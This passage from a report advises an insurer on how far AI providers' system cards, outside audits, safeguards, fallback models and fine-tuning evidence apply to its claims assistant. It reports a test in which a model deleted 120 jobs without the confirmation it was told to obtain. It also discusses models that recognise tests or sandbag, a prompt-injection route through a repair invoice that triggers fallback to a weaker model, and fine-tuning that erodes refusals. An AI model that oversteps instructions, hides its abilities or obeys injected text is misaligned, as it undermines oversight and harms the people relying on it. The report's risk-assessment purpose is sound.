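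AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2. The insurer shouldn't infer from their earlier work what each one examined this time. If that information isn't in the system card, the insurer should note its absence in the file.

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. CAISI also tests open-weight models, which it can download without asking the developer. Brundage and colleagues count the work of CAISI and AISI among the deepest outside access that providers had given by January 2026, along with pilots by METR and Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies deception by AI models. Even so, they say this access went no further than the following:

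- testing over an API, including variants without the usual safety training
- the model's written reasoning
- a limited set of internal documents
- one staff interview
- private assurances from the company about specific claims

Outside testers also rarely had more than a few weeks, and often only days, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. They had far less computing power and fewer staff than the provider's own safety teams. A finding that "outside experts could not break the safeguards" may therefore reflect the short testing time as much as the strength of the safeguards.

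### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced arrangements for outsiders to work within the company. Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk evaluators, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

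METR is the only evaluator on these terms, which are the top tier of a three-tier scheme. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier, such as SecureBio, carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. This matters for the bank's question about CBRN risk because SecureBio is the biosecurity specialist. If SecureBio publishes no criticism of a Claude model, the insurer can't tell whether SecureBio found nothing to criticise or didn't get approval to publish.

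OpenAI named four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
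- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish what it finds.

All of this concerns unauthorised action by a model and doesn't test weapons knowledge, so the insurer can't use it to support a CBRN entry.

Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards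 exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it has an interest in the story, but the restrictions it lists come mostly from announcements by OpenAI and its assessors. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a report on a Russian technology site, says that OpenAI can make Apollo redact confidential data and some of the evidence, but can't suppress a conclusion for being unfavourable. Readers may therefore get some of Apollo's conclusions without the evidence needed to check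 them.

On-site access doesn't guarantee a thorough investigation. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit spent six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which, their report warns, have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". An insurer that quotes the finding that about 700 agents joined the attack should add that it comes from a short investigation in which AI agents did much of the analysis.

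### When a card says that outside testers agreed

Suppose a system card says, "External testing was consistent with our assessment." The insurer can record that somebody outside the provider tested something, and that the provider reports no contradiction. The sentence doesn't establish that the testers examined the released model, covered the risk in question, or endorsed the provider's decision about a threshold. If they ran the provider's tests with the provider's harness, any design mistake would affect both sets of results.

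The value of agreement depends mostly on how likely the testers were to find a problem if there was one. Say the insurer thinks there is a 20% chance that the safeguards have a serious flaw. If a tester who would find such a flaw half the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 11%. If the tester had only two days and would have found it one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 18%. The insurer can't calculate these figures for a real test, but it can look for how many hours the testers had, what access they had and what methods they used. Agreement is worth even less if the provider could have left a bad result out of the card.

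Disagreement is usually stronger evidence than agreement. One working jailbreak proves that the safeguards can fail, but a failed search shows only that these testers didn't find one. Brundage and colleagues similarly write that the worst behaviour found in an evaluation is only a lower bound on the worst harm possible.

The insurer should also check whether the tester has published anything itself. If AISI's own report matches the card, the insurer can cite AISI directly. Otherwise it should write "the provider reports that AISI found", so that the bank knows whose account it is reading.

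### What the disclosure studies found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company names the outside parties it hired to evaluate risk. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

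The index's average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers kept only nine of the earlier indicators unchanged, made several others stricter, and assessed a different set of companies, so the drop doesn't measure how much less companies published. Some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, but the effect of that on the average is hard to separate from the effect of the stricter scoring.

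The individual indicators are more useful to the insurer than the average:

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Evaluated risks before release and published the results at release | 4 (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI) |
| Named the outside parties hired to evaluate risk | 5 (the same four and Amazon) |
| Published evaluations of how well the safeguards trained into the model work | 3 (Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI) |
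| Published the code and prompts needed to repeat the risk evaluation | 1 (IBM) |
| Published the code and prompts needed to repeat the safeguard evaluation | 0 |
| Reported how far the training data overlapped with the test questions | 0 |

OpenAI and Anthropic did better than most on naming testers and reporting results, but an outsider couldn't repeat either company's risk evaluations. Google didn't name the testers it hired, so a company that builds on Gemini may have to write "unnamed external testers" in its file. Like the STREAM checklist for biology benchmarks, the index rates the reporting and not the tests, so IBM's total of 95 isn't a safety score. The scores also cover models that were current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, so the insurer should check each item against the system card for the model it uses.

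Reuel and colleagues studied social impact evaluations by examining 186 reports that developers issued at release and 183 sources published after release, most of them by third parties. They also interviewed developers. The developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and had declined over time for bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more rigorously. In the interviews, developers said they often gave disclosure a low priority unless it affected product adoption or legal compliance, which suggests that providers might publish more if either depended on it.

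A customer's written request may therefore have some effect, especially if many customers ask for the same thing. But the study can't support any claim about CBRN or cyber reporting. The researchers excluded reports by AISI, METR and Apollo from their figures because those reports mostly cover subjects outside the study's scope, such as biosecurity.

A provider's system card describes what it did for one model, while its safety framework describes what it promises to do for all its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded 12 such frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

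All 12 companies scored zero on committing to let external evaluators report their findings without interference or suppression. None scored above 25% on having outsiders vet the evaluation methods. Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25% on letting third parties replicate the evaluations.

These grades measure written commitments, so a company with good practices and a vague framework would score badly. The researchers also chose a demanding benchmark, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its framework. Anthropic has since replaced the version they graded. It has agreed not to veto METR's publications, a kind of promise that none of the graded frameworks contained, but this agreement applies only to METR and may not cover a biosecurity review. An insurer that cites an outside test should look for that test's publication terms rather than rely on a general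 policy.

### When a model recognises a test

Tests of behaviour often look artificial, for example because the task is unusually tidy or a forbidden file is right next to the assigned one. If a model detects that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. It could also deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

An independent tester's simulated office or network may look just as artificial as the provider's, so the model may recognise that it is being tested there too. Recognising a test can also make the model's behaviour look worse, as it may have done in AISI's simulation with Astra. The insurer therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that the true rate of bad behaviour is higher than the measured rate.

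A positive capability finding is much less vulnerable to the model recognising that it is being tested. If a model completes an attack on a simulated network, it has the ability to do so, whatever it believed about the network. A low capability score is less certain, because the model might have held back. Rates of misbehaviour, such as how often an agent makes an unauthorised transaction, are the most vulnerable. The insurer relies on those rates for its claims assistant, so it should check whether the testers looked for signs that the model recognised the test, and how often they found them.

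Testers can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, such as "this looks like a test", but a model may recognise one without writing this down. They can also study its internal activity, as Goodfire does, or compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. All these methods require more access than an ordinary API account provides. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had rarely seen the model's reasoning, and that some received only fixed examples rather than the reasoning for each of their own queries.

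Anthropic now expects outside evaluators to be able to spot when an evaluation has failed, for example because a model is pretending to be aligned. Apollo's project at OpenAI will also look for models that hide sabotage during testing. These steps suggest that the companies take the problem seriously, but they don't yet give the insurer a figure to include in its model-risk documentation.

### When the test setup differs from the live service

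An outside tester's conclusion about a model may not apply to the service the provider sells, even if the testing was competent. That service also includes system instructions, filters, tools, usage limits and sometimes software that routes requests to different models. The provider can change any of these without changing the model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

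The model can also change during testing. Updates have invalidated outside evaluators' earlier results partway through a test, and providers have switched to weaker or compressed versions when their servers were overloaded, without telling the evaluators. A tester who sees only the model's answers may not notice, which is a reason to prefer reports that give the exact model version and test dates.

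A provider's monitoring is hard to test because the tester's special status can distort the result. Testers need high usage limits and an account that the provider won't suspend to measure a model's capabilities, but the provider has to treat them like anyone else if they want to find out whether it would catch a real attacker. An attacker might also split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests from several accounts, whereas most tests examine one use at a time. A claim that "the safeguards resisted outside testing" may therefore cover only refusals and classifiers, and leave open whether the provider would detect a patient attacker.

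### Proposals for stronger assurance

The most detailed proposal, from Brundage and colleagues, is for four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who might get more work if audits became common.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | Readiness in January 2026 |
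|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system over an API, in several versions and with safety classifiers on or off, plus some internal information | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings, unredacted safety documents, past incidents, and staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
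| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, with authority to investigate any concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Systems, hardware and governance in enough depth to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Audits at these levels could find mistakes but would be less likely to uncover fraud. METR's access at Anthropic, as Infobae describes it, looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, although Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture.

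The proposal would help downstream companies most by having auditors list the assumptions behind each conclusion and treat the conclusion as valid only while those assumptions hold. An insurer could then see that a finding had expired because the provider had changed a filter, instead of discovering this by accident.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and California has passed a law on a registry of auditors. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition expects auditors to work like financial accounting firms, verifying safety protocols and legal compliance. But financial auditors have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Registration would also be weak evidence of an auditor's skill unless the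 state tests for it.

Six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to internal controls and outside auditors in the White House accord of September 2026, which is voluntary and not legally enforceable. OpenAI says its four assessors are partly a way of meeting the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from stricter rules, but the question is fair. AVERI's proposal includes a body to supervise auditors that could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

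Audits at the higher levels would be expensive, and providers would bear much of the burden in staff time as well as fees. Brundage and colleagues respond that the level should match the harm a wrong conclusion could cause, and that auditors should automate routine checks. That seems reasonable for a small model that can do little damage, but it is less reassuring for the most capable models, where the case for an AAL-3 audit is strongest and nobody yet knows how to do one.

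Secrecy limits an audit less than it limits a public report. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the provider's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, then publish their conclusions and say whether the redactions were reasonable. Readers would still have to trust the auditors, so the rules on payment and conflicts of interest matter more.

Scarce expertise may be the hardest problem to solve. METR is now assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an insurer that compares the two providers may be relying on the same small organisation for both. Governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, and private auditors recruit from the same pool as the AI companies. AVERI proposes letting auditors combine specialists from several firms and requiring a waiting period before anyone moves between a provider and its auditor. The waiting period would protect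 independence, but it would also take qualified people out of an already small pool. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* warns that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

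## When a finding holds for a product built on an unmodified model

The provider's findings about the model may not hold for the insurer's claims assistant, even though the insurer hasn't changed the model. The provider tested the model with its own harness and settings, and often with the safeguards off. The assistant has its own instructions, claims database, tools and users, and it reaches the model through one of several access routes.

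### The argument for inherited assurance

Suppose the assistant runs on Claude Opus 5. The insurer wants to cite two findings from the system card: the model falls short of CB-2, and outside testers found no new universal jailbreak of its cyber safeguards. For either finding to hold for the assistant, the insurer has to assume that:

1. The finding is true of the configuration that was tested.
2. The product uses the same version of the model.
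3. The product's harness doesn't raise the ability in question.
4. The safeguards counted in the finding operate on the product's access route.
5. The threat that the testers considered covers the product's users and permissions.
6. Nothing relevant has changed since the test.

Not every finding depends on all of these premises. Safeguard findings depend heavily on premise 4, but capability findings from tests with safeguards off don't depend on it. Premise 3 matters most when the provider concluded that the model *can't* do something, because a better harness could prove that conclusion wrong.

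### The tested configuration and the version in use

A system card can report results from several configurations. By default, the results in the Opus 5 card come from the final model with its safeguards, but many of the results a company would quote in its risk file come from other configurations. Anthropic ran the cyber capability tests with safeguards off and tested the robustness of the safeguards on an earlier version. For chemical and biological risk, it reports the highest score from several versions, one of which had no safety training.

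Using the highest score is cautious for a capability finding, since it is more likely to overstate the released model's ability than to understate it. The choice of configuration matters more for tests of behaviour. Anthropic measured responses to harmful requests both over the API without a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and in its own app with one. The model did better in the app. The insurer uses the API, so it should quote the API result. The insurer's own system prompt may improve or worsen that result, and only the insurer can test its effect.

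A more serious objection to premise 1 is that the testers may not have brought out the model's full ability. Anthropic argues, partly from the results of one trial, that Opus 5 is weaker than Claude Mythos 5 at long biology projects. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 unranked designs the first time and nothing the second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, replies that a smart user would notice the problem, give better instructions and try again.

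Anthropic's coding results give his objection some support. On the FrontierCode benchmark, Opus 5 lost points at high effort settings because it made unrequested changes, and a brief instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the loss. This doesn't prove that an instruction would also fix the biology problem. But three runs are weak evidence of what a skilled user could achieve, so the insurer should present the CB-2 result as Anthropic's judgement.

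Premise 2 can fail without anyone at the company noticing, because some model names are aliases that the provider can point at different versions. On its developer page *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI warns projects with approved cyber access that "alias resolution can change" and depends on what the customer is approved for. Two customers could therefore send the same name and reach different models. The best protection is to request a fixed version, where the provider offers one, and to log the model name returned with each answer.

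### What the harness and other components add

A harness can raise a model's scores without any change to the model. In one version of the ExploitBench hacking test, Anthropic's harness prompted Opus 5 to keep trying whenever it stopped early. Opus 5's average rose from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 steps towards a working exploit. On a test of finding obscure facts online, a team of ten copies of Opus 5 scored 93.6%, 3.1 points higher than the best single copy.

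These gains are modest, and the insurer's harness is much weaker than the ones in the tests. ExploitBench gave the model 300 turns and up to 12 hours, whereas a claims assistant might take five turns and search one database. The insurer can therefore defend premise 3 easily. A company that connects the model to protein-design software would find this much harder, because the software could supply an ability the model lacked in the provider's test.

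Neumann and Singh raise a broader objection, which applies to the form of the whole argument. They argue that testing a model or any other component in isolation misses what happens when components interact. They call the accumulated effect a "cascade", and illustrate it with a mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff:

1. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed.
2. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights.
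3. A separate AI service reads all this and wrongly predicts a crisis.
4. The chatbot's model writes a response to the supposed crisis, and the company files a formal report.

When a chatbot produces a bad outcome, each component may have worked as designed, and a test of the model alone would have found nothing wrong. A test of the finished chatbot might reveal the outcome but not its cause. Neumann and Singh expect agents to make auditing even harder, because agents can choose their tools as they go.

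The insurer could have a similar problem with safeguards. Suppose its software shortens long conversations before sending them to the provider. The provider's classifier would check only the shortened text, which might omit details that would have made it block the request. This could happen even if the classifier and the shortening tool each passed their own tests.

The paper, which Neumann and Singh presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, is conceptual. It reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen or how serious they are. Neumann and Singh also call for system-wide audits in addition to tests of models. The insurer can still cite the provider's tests for abilities it can't measure itself, but it should test the assembled product for everything else. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* similarly advises developers to attack their own applications,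 for example by trying to redirect them with prompt injection.

### Which safeguards reach the product

The classifiers that a provider runs on its own servers are the easiest safeguards to inherit, because the insurer doesn't have to install anything. For Opus 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic first screens all traffic with a probe that reads the model's internal activity. A separate AI model then examines whatever the probe flags and helps decide whether to block it.

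Other safeguards need the company's help, as the table shows.

| Safeguard | What the provider does | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Screens requests and blocks some of them | Handle refusals properly, and choose carefully which model gets a second try |
| Blocking individual users (OpenAI) | Detects suspicious use and blocks the user's identifier | Send a stable identifier for each user, and stop blocked users from opening new accounts |
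| Looking for misuse across many requests (Anthropic's most capable models) | Keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days and screens them automatically | Accept the retention, including on a cloud platform |
| Vetted cyber access (OpenAI) | Approves a particular organisation, project, model and product | Stay within the approval, check sensitive actions before the agent takes them, and keep logs |

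OpenAI's safety identifier is a code for one end user. The downstream company can create it by hashing the user's email address, which hides the address. If OpenAI detects enough suspicious cyber activity, it can suspend that user after warnings and human review. If the company doesn't send identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI blocks an identifier after a high-confidence violation and can't currently unblock it.

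OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them, so the insurer could follow every rule and still lack a safeguard that it cites in its file. The safeguard could also cover only part of its product, because identifiers don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs or sessions. If the insurer adds a voice feature that uses a different API, it has to send the identifiers there too.

Companies with zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't store their prompts or answers, get different safeguards. OpenAI applies additional blocks to their individual requests. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for the models it lists in *Covered Models*, currently the Fable and Mythos models, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic offers eligible customers a temporary exception for their own internal applications. The real-time classifiers still run under the exception, but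 Anthropic can't review conversations it hasn't kept, so these customers have less protection than with the standard service. Opus 5 isn't on the list and works with zero data retention.

The retention rule also applies when a company gets a listed model through a cloud reseller. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to Claude through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer can choose a mode in which AWS stores nothing and shares nothing with the model's provider. Bedrock then rejects requests to models that require retention. An insurer whose security team has imposed that mode across the company can't use Fable through Bedrock, though the rejected requests make the problem obvious. Classifiers still run when a company uses Fable 5 through Bedrock, since AWS documents how the service returns the model's refusals on cyber grounds.

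A product can also have fewer safeguards than the standard service because its developer asked for fewer. OpenAI's approval for Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders, covers a specific project and product, and the more permissive Daybreak Red needs separate approval. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program removes some blocks on Opus 5. A company in one of these programmes shouldn't cite tests of the standard safeguards as evidence about its own access. OpenAI also says that approval doesn't configure the customer's tools or limit what its agent may attack.

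OpenAI's API and its coding agent, Codex, have different automated cyber safeguards, so a finding about Codex doesn't establish how well an agent built on the API is protected.

### Conditions that other industries write down

When accountants audit a payroll processor or a cloud host, their report (often called a SOC report, for System and Organization Controls) can list "complementary user entity controls", which the service company assumed its customers would operate when it designed its system. These controls are necessary, together with the company's own, to meet the stated objectives. For example, a payroll processor can't cut off a former employee's access unless the employer reports that the person has left. The auditor's conclusion doesn't cover a customer that fails to operate these controls.

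OpenAI's safety identifiers fit this definition well. System cards usually don't list such controls, so the insurer has to collect them from developer documentation, which the provider can edit at any time.

Car safety engineers have a similar concept for components. Under the standard ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a "safety element out of context", such as a controller chip, without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier states its assumptions about how the component will be used, and the safety claim is valid only under those assumptions. The carmaker therefore has to check that they hold in its car. If one doesn't, someone has to analyse the difference and change the component or the car.

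A general-purpose model is also a component developed without knowledge of the final product, but this comparison makes system cards look better than they are. Providers scatter their assumptions across test descriptions, and no certifier checks whether they have stated them all. The insurer has to list the assumptions for its own product, such as "claims handlers cannot make the assistant run code".

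### When an older model answers

If a classifier blocks a request to one of Anthropic's stronger models, an older model may answer instead. This is called fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how it works in Anthropic's apps:

| Model the user chose | Subject of the flagged request | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Cyberattacks | Opus 4.8 answers |
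| Opus 5 | Biology | No fallback, and safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Cyberattacks | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Opus 5.5 | Biology with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 answers |
| Either | Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning | Anthropic blocks the request |

A product on Opus 5 can therefore rest on two system cards, and one on Opus 5.5 can rest on three.

Fallback is on by default in the apps, but API customers have to set it up. Without it, a blocked request returns what looks like a successful response, with a refusal code and possibly no text. If the insurer's software checks only for errors, a claims handler might see a blank answer and not know why.

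Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes two main options for API customers. A company can name up to three fallback models, so it can choose ones whose cards it has read. Or it can choose "default" and let Anthropic pick a model based on the subject of the refusal. Anthropic can change these picks and doesn't publish them in the API's list of models, so naming the models seems better for a company that has to document its product. On Bedrock, Anthropic's servers don't retry a refused request on a fallback model, so the company has to do it with its own software or Anthropic's developer kit.

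Every API response includes the name of the model that answered, but a company can still miss a switch to an older model if it only counts the markers that usually signal one. After a fallback, the API may send the rest of the conversation straight to the older model for about an hour, and those later answers don't contain the marker. The insurer should therefore log the model name for every answer.

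The Opus 5 card reports how often fallback happened on FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard science and engineering tasks. Classifiers refused 5% of requests to Opus 5, affecting 4% of task attempts, and 42% of requests to Fable 5, affecting 26% of attempts. After a refusal, Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5's score of 33.7% therefore includes some work by Opus 4.8, which scored 18.7% by itself, so the score probably understates what Fable 5 can do.

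The insurer shouldn't expect the same fallback rates for motor claims, which rarely resemble computational biology or hacking. But its rate may not be zero, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A document in a claim can trigger a fallback even if the user's question is harmless.

An older model can also behave worse. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 5 alone on several measures of behaviour, including willingness to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic still considers the combined system safer, because Opus 4.8 is less capable of causing harm. This is a good argument about misuse but less convincing for an agent that has to resist manipulation. In a prompt injection test that Mowshowitz quotes from the card, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against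 Opus 5. An attacker could, in principle, put text about hacking in a repair invoice to trigger the fallback, then try to take control of Opus 4.8. An insurer that lets its assistant approve payments might prefer to stop the task and ask a person instead of switching models.

### Whose misuse, and with what permissions

Providers test for threats from the general public, such as a novice who wants to make a known weapon. They don't know who uses the insurer's assistant or what it can do with a claims file, so a card contains no finding about a dishonest claims handler who uses the assistant to approve a friend's claim. Premise 5 therefore fails for most harm that involves the insurer's own systems, and the card can't supply the missing evidence.

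The premise is easier to defend for weapons misuse. Someone who wants weapons advice could use the provider's own app, so the claims assistant adds little risk unless it makes misuse easier, for example by weakening a safeguard or hiding who is asking. An insurer that sends all its traffic to OpenAI without user identifiers hides who is asking, because OpenAI sees one organisation instead of 200 people. Sending identifiers therefore makes it easier to argue that the product doesn't add to the risk.

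A product can also be safer than the model the provider tested. OpenAI recommends that developers require users to log in, limit how much they can type, and replace free text with menus where possible. If a claims handler can only choose "summarise", "check coverage" or "draft a letter", most jailbreaks that depend on typed prompts won't work. Prompt injection through instructions hidden in uploaded documents might still work.

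### Changes after the test

Premise 6 is almost never literally true. Within days of releasing Fable 5, Anthropic changed one of the safeguards described in the model's system card. The original safeguard made the model less helpful with some requests about developing advanced AI and didn't tell the user. The software developer Simon Willison reported that Anthropic apologised after complaints and switched to a visible fallback. A company that had copied the card's description into its model-risk documentation would have had to correct it almost immediately.

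A product can also lose its model. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after their launch, because of the US export-control directive. Opus 4.8 stayed available. A company that switched to it that day would have kept its product running, but its risk file would still have described Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

But most changes don't affect most findings. A new price or a faster server doesn't change what the model knows about pathogens. The insurer can narrow the premise to changes in the model, the safeguards, the access route, and the product's tools and users, and review the finding when one of these changes.

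Some of those changes, such as an adjusted classifier, are hard to see from outside. A company can partly address this by sending the same 50 harmless questions every month, including some close to subjects the classifiers block, and counting the refusals. A sudden change in the count would be a reason to look for an announcement or ask the provider. It wouldn't show whether the safeguards had become better or worse at stopping real misuse.

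### Four products

**An internal document summariser** lets a company's employees log in and upload documents, which the model summarises without using tools. Premise 3 holds because this setup gives the model less help than the provider's tests did. Premise 5 is also easy to defend for weapons and hacking, since the company knows its users and the model can't take actions. The company can reasonably inherit the provider's capability findings and rely on the real-time classifiers. The main problem is likely to be fallback. A toxicology report in an injury claim might trigger Opus 5.5's biology classifier. Opus 5 would then write the summary or, without fallback, the employee would get no summary.

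The users of a public biology tutor are similar to the people described in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of the basic technical background those people have, and it treats Opus 5 as able to help them significantly. This unfavourable finding also applies to the tutor, so the case for the tutor depends on premise 4.

If the tutor runs on an OpenAI model, the company should make students log in and should send OpenAI an identifier for each one. OpenAI lets products with anonymous previews send a session code instead, but a blocked student could probably start a new session. The company also has to check its own teaching materials, because premise 3 may fail as well if the tutor can search a library of detailed laboratory protocols. Anthropic's programme for verified life sciences organisations gives access for an organisation's internal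 research and not for its students, so the company can't use it to get round the blocks.

**A coding agent with internet access** can run commands and work for hours, much like the models in the provider's hacking tests. The capability findings therefore carry over well, and the company should plan for an agent that can write exploits. The provider's classifiers also apply if the company uses standard access.

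The company can't rely on the provider's evaluations for assurance that its agent will stay within its permissions. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, Opus 5 received a reminder to get the user's explicit confirmation, in the current turn, before deleting data. The model treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as sufficient and deleted 120 jobs. A written rule is useful, but the company also needs limits that don't depend on the model's interpretation. OpenAI advises developers to restrict the agent's access to files and networks independently of the model, pause risky actions for human approval, and block sensitive actions when no reviewer is available.

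Suppose a company's file cites the Opus 4.8 system card, but the model name in its software now points to Opus 5. The card's findings are still true of Opus 4.8, but the product no longer uses that model. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage cyberattacks, Opus 4.8 solved 24.4% of the challenges and Opus 5 solved 33.7%, so the file understates the current model's hacking ability. It also overstates the current model's vulnerability to prompt injection, which Opus 5 resists better than Opus 4.8.

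The company can't assume that an upgrade makes the product safer or more dangerous overall, so it has to read the new card. A model change is the easiest of the four problems to catch, because a short script can compare the model name in each response with the name in the risk file and alert someone when they differ. This works only if the response gives the exact version rather than an alias.

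## Fine-tuned models and open weights

If an insurer fine-tunes a provider's model on ten thousand settled claims, the provider's system card describes a model the insurer no longer uses. Findings about what the model can do will probably still hold after so little training, but findings about what it refuses to do may not. The insurer could easily miss a change in refusals because the model might handle claims better than before. A company that downloads a model's weights also doesn't get the safeguards that run on the provider's servers.

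### Why refusals are easier to lose than abilities

A model acquires most of its knowledge and skill in a long first stage of training, called pre-training. It learns to refuse dangerous requests later, in a much shorter stage. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters that underlie both the knowledge and the refusals. Fine-tuning on ten thousand motor claims is unlikely to teach the model about pathogens or exploits, because the claims contain nothing about either. But the model does what the user asked in every example, which may be enough to weaken its refusals.

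The insurer should therefore look for capability results from a "helpful-only" version, which has reduced safety training. A fine-tuned model with weakened refusals may behave more like that version than like the released one. The insurer should be more careful with findings that a model lacks an ability, because a company that fine-tunes on laboratory protocols could supply the knowledge the model lacked when the provider tested it.

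| Finding about the original model | After light training on unrelated data | After heavy training in a related field | With unchanged weights on the company's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can do a dangerous task | Probably still true | Probably still true, and perhaps an underestimate | Still true |
| It can't do a dangerous task | Probably still true | Unknown without a new test | Still true with similar tools and computing time |
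| It refuses harmful requests | Unknown without a new test | Unknown without a new test | Still true of the model's own refusals |
| The provider's classifiers block harmful requests | True only if the provider hosts the new model behind them | True only if the provider hosts the new model behind them | No longer true |
| As an agent, it rarely exceeds its instructions | Unknown without a new test | Unknown without a new test | As uncertain as for any other product |

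### What the fine-tuning experiments found

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction-following datasets. Both models then complied with harmful requests more often, although the fine-tuning was not intended to weaken their refusals.

Those models are long out of date, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites four more papers, from 2024 and 2025, in which harmless examples damaged a model's safety training. It also reviews the proposed explanations. Safety training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer and depend on a small share of the parameters, so a slight disturbance could undo it. A model may also drift back towards what it learned in pre-training, because pre-training used far more data. Other researchers study the new examples, including how closely they resemble the original safety-training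 data.

Two harmless datasets of the same size could weaken a model's refusals by very different amounts if the specific examples matter. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on motor claims therefore can't conclude that the model's refusals are intact just because the subject is harmless.

Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards in audio and image models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of the effect in audio models, which would matter to an insurer that fine-tunes a model on recorded phone calls. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, found that harmless fine-tuning often let harmful output return while image quality and obedience to the prompt stayed the same or improved, which it calls "silent" degradation. The insurer could miss a similar loss of safety if it approved its new model on accuracy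 alone.

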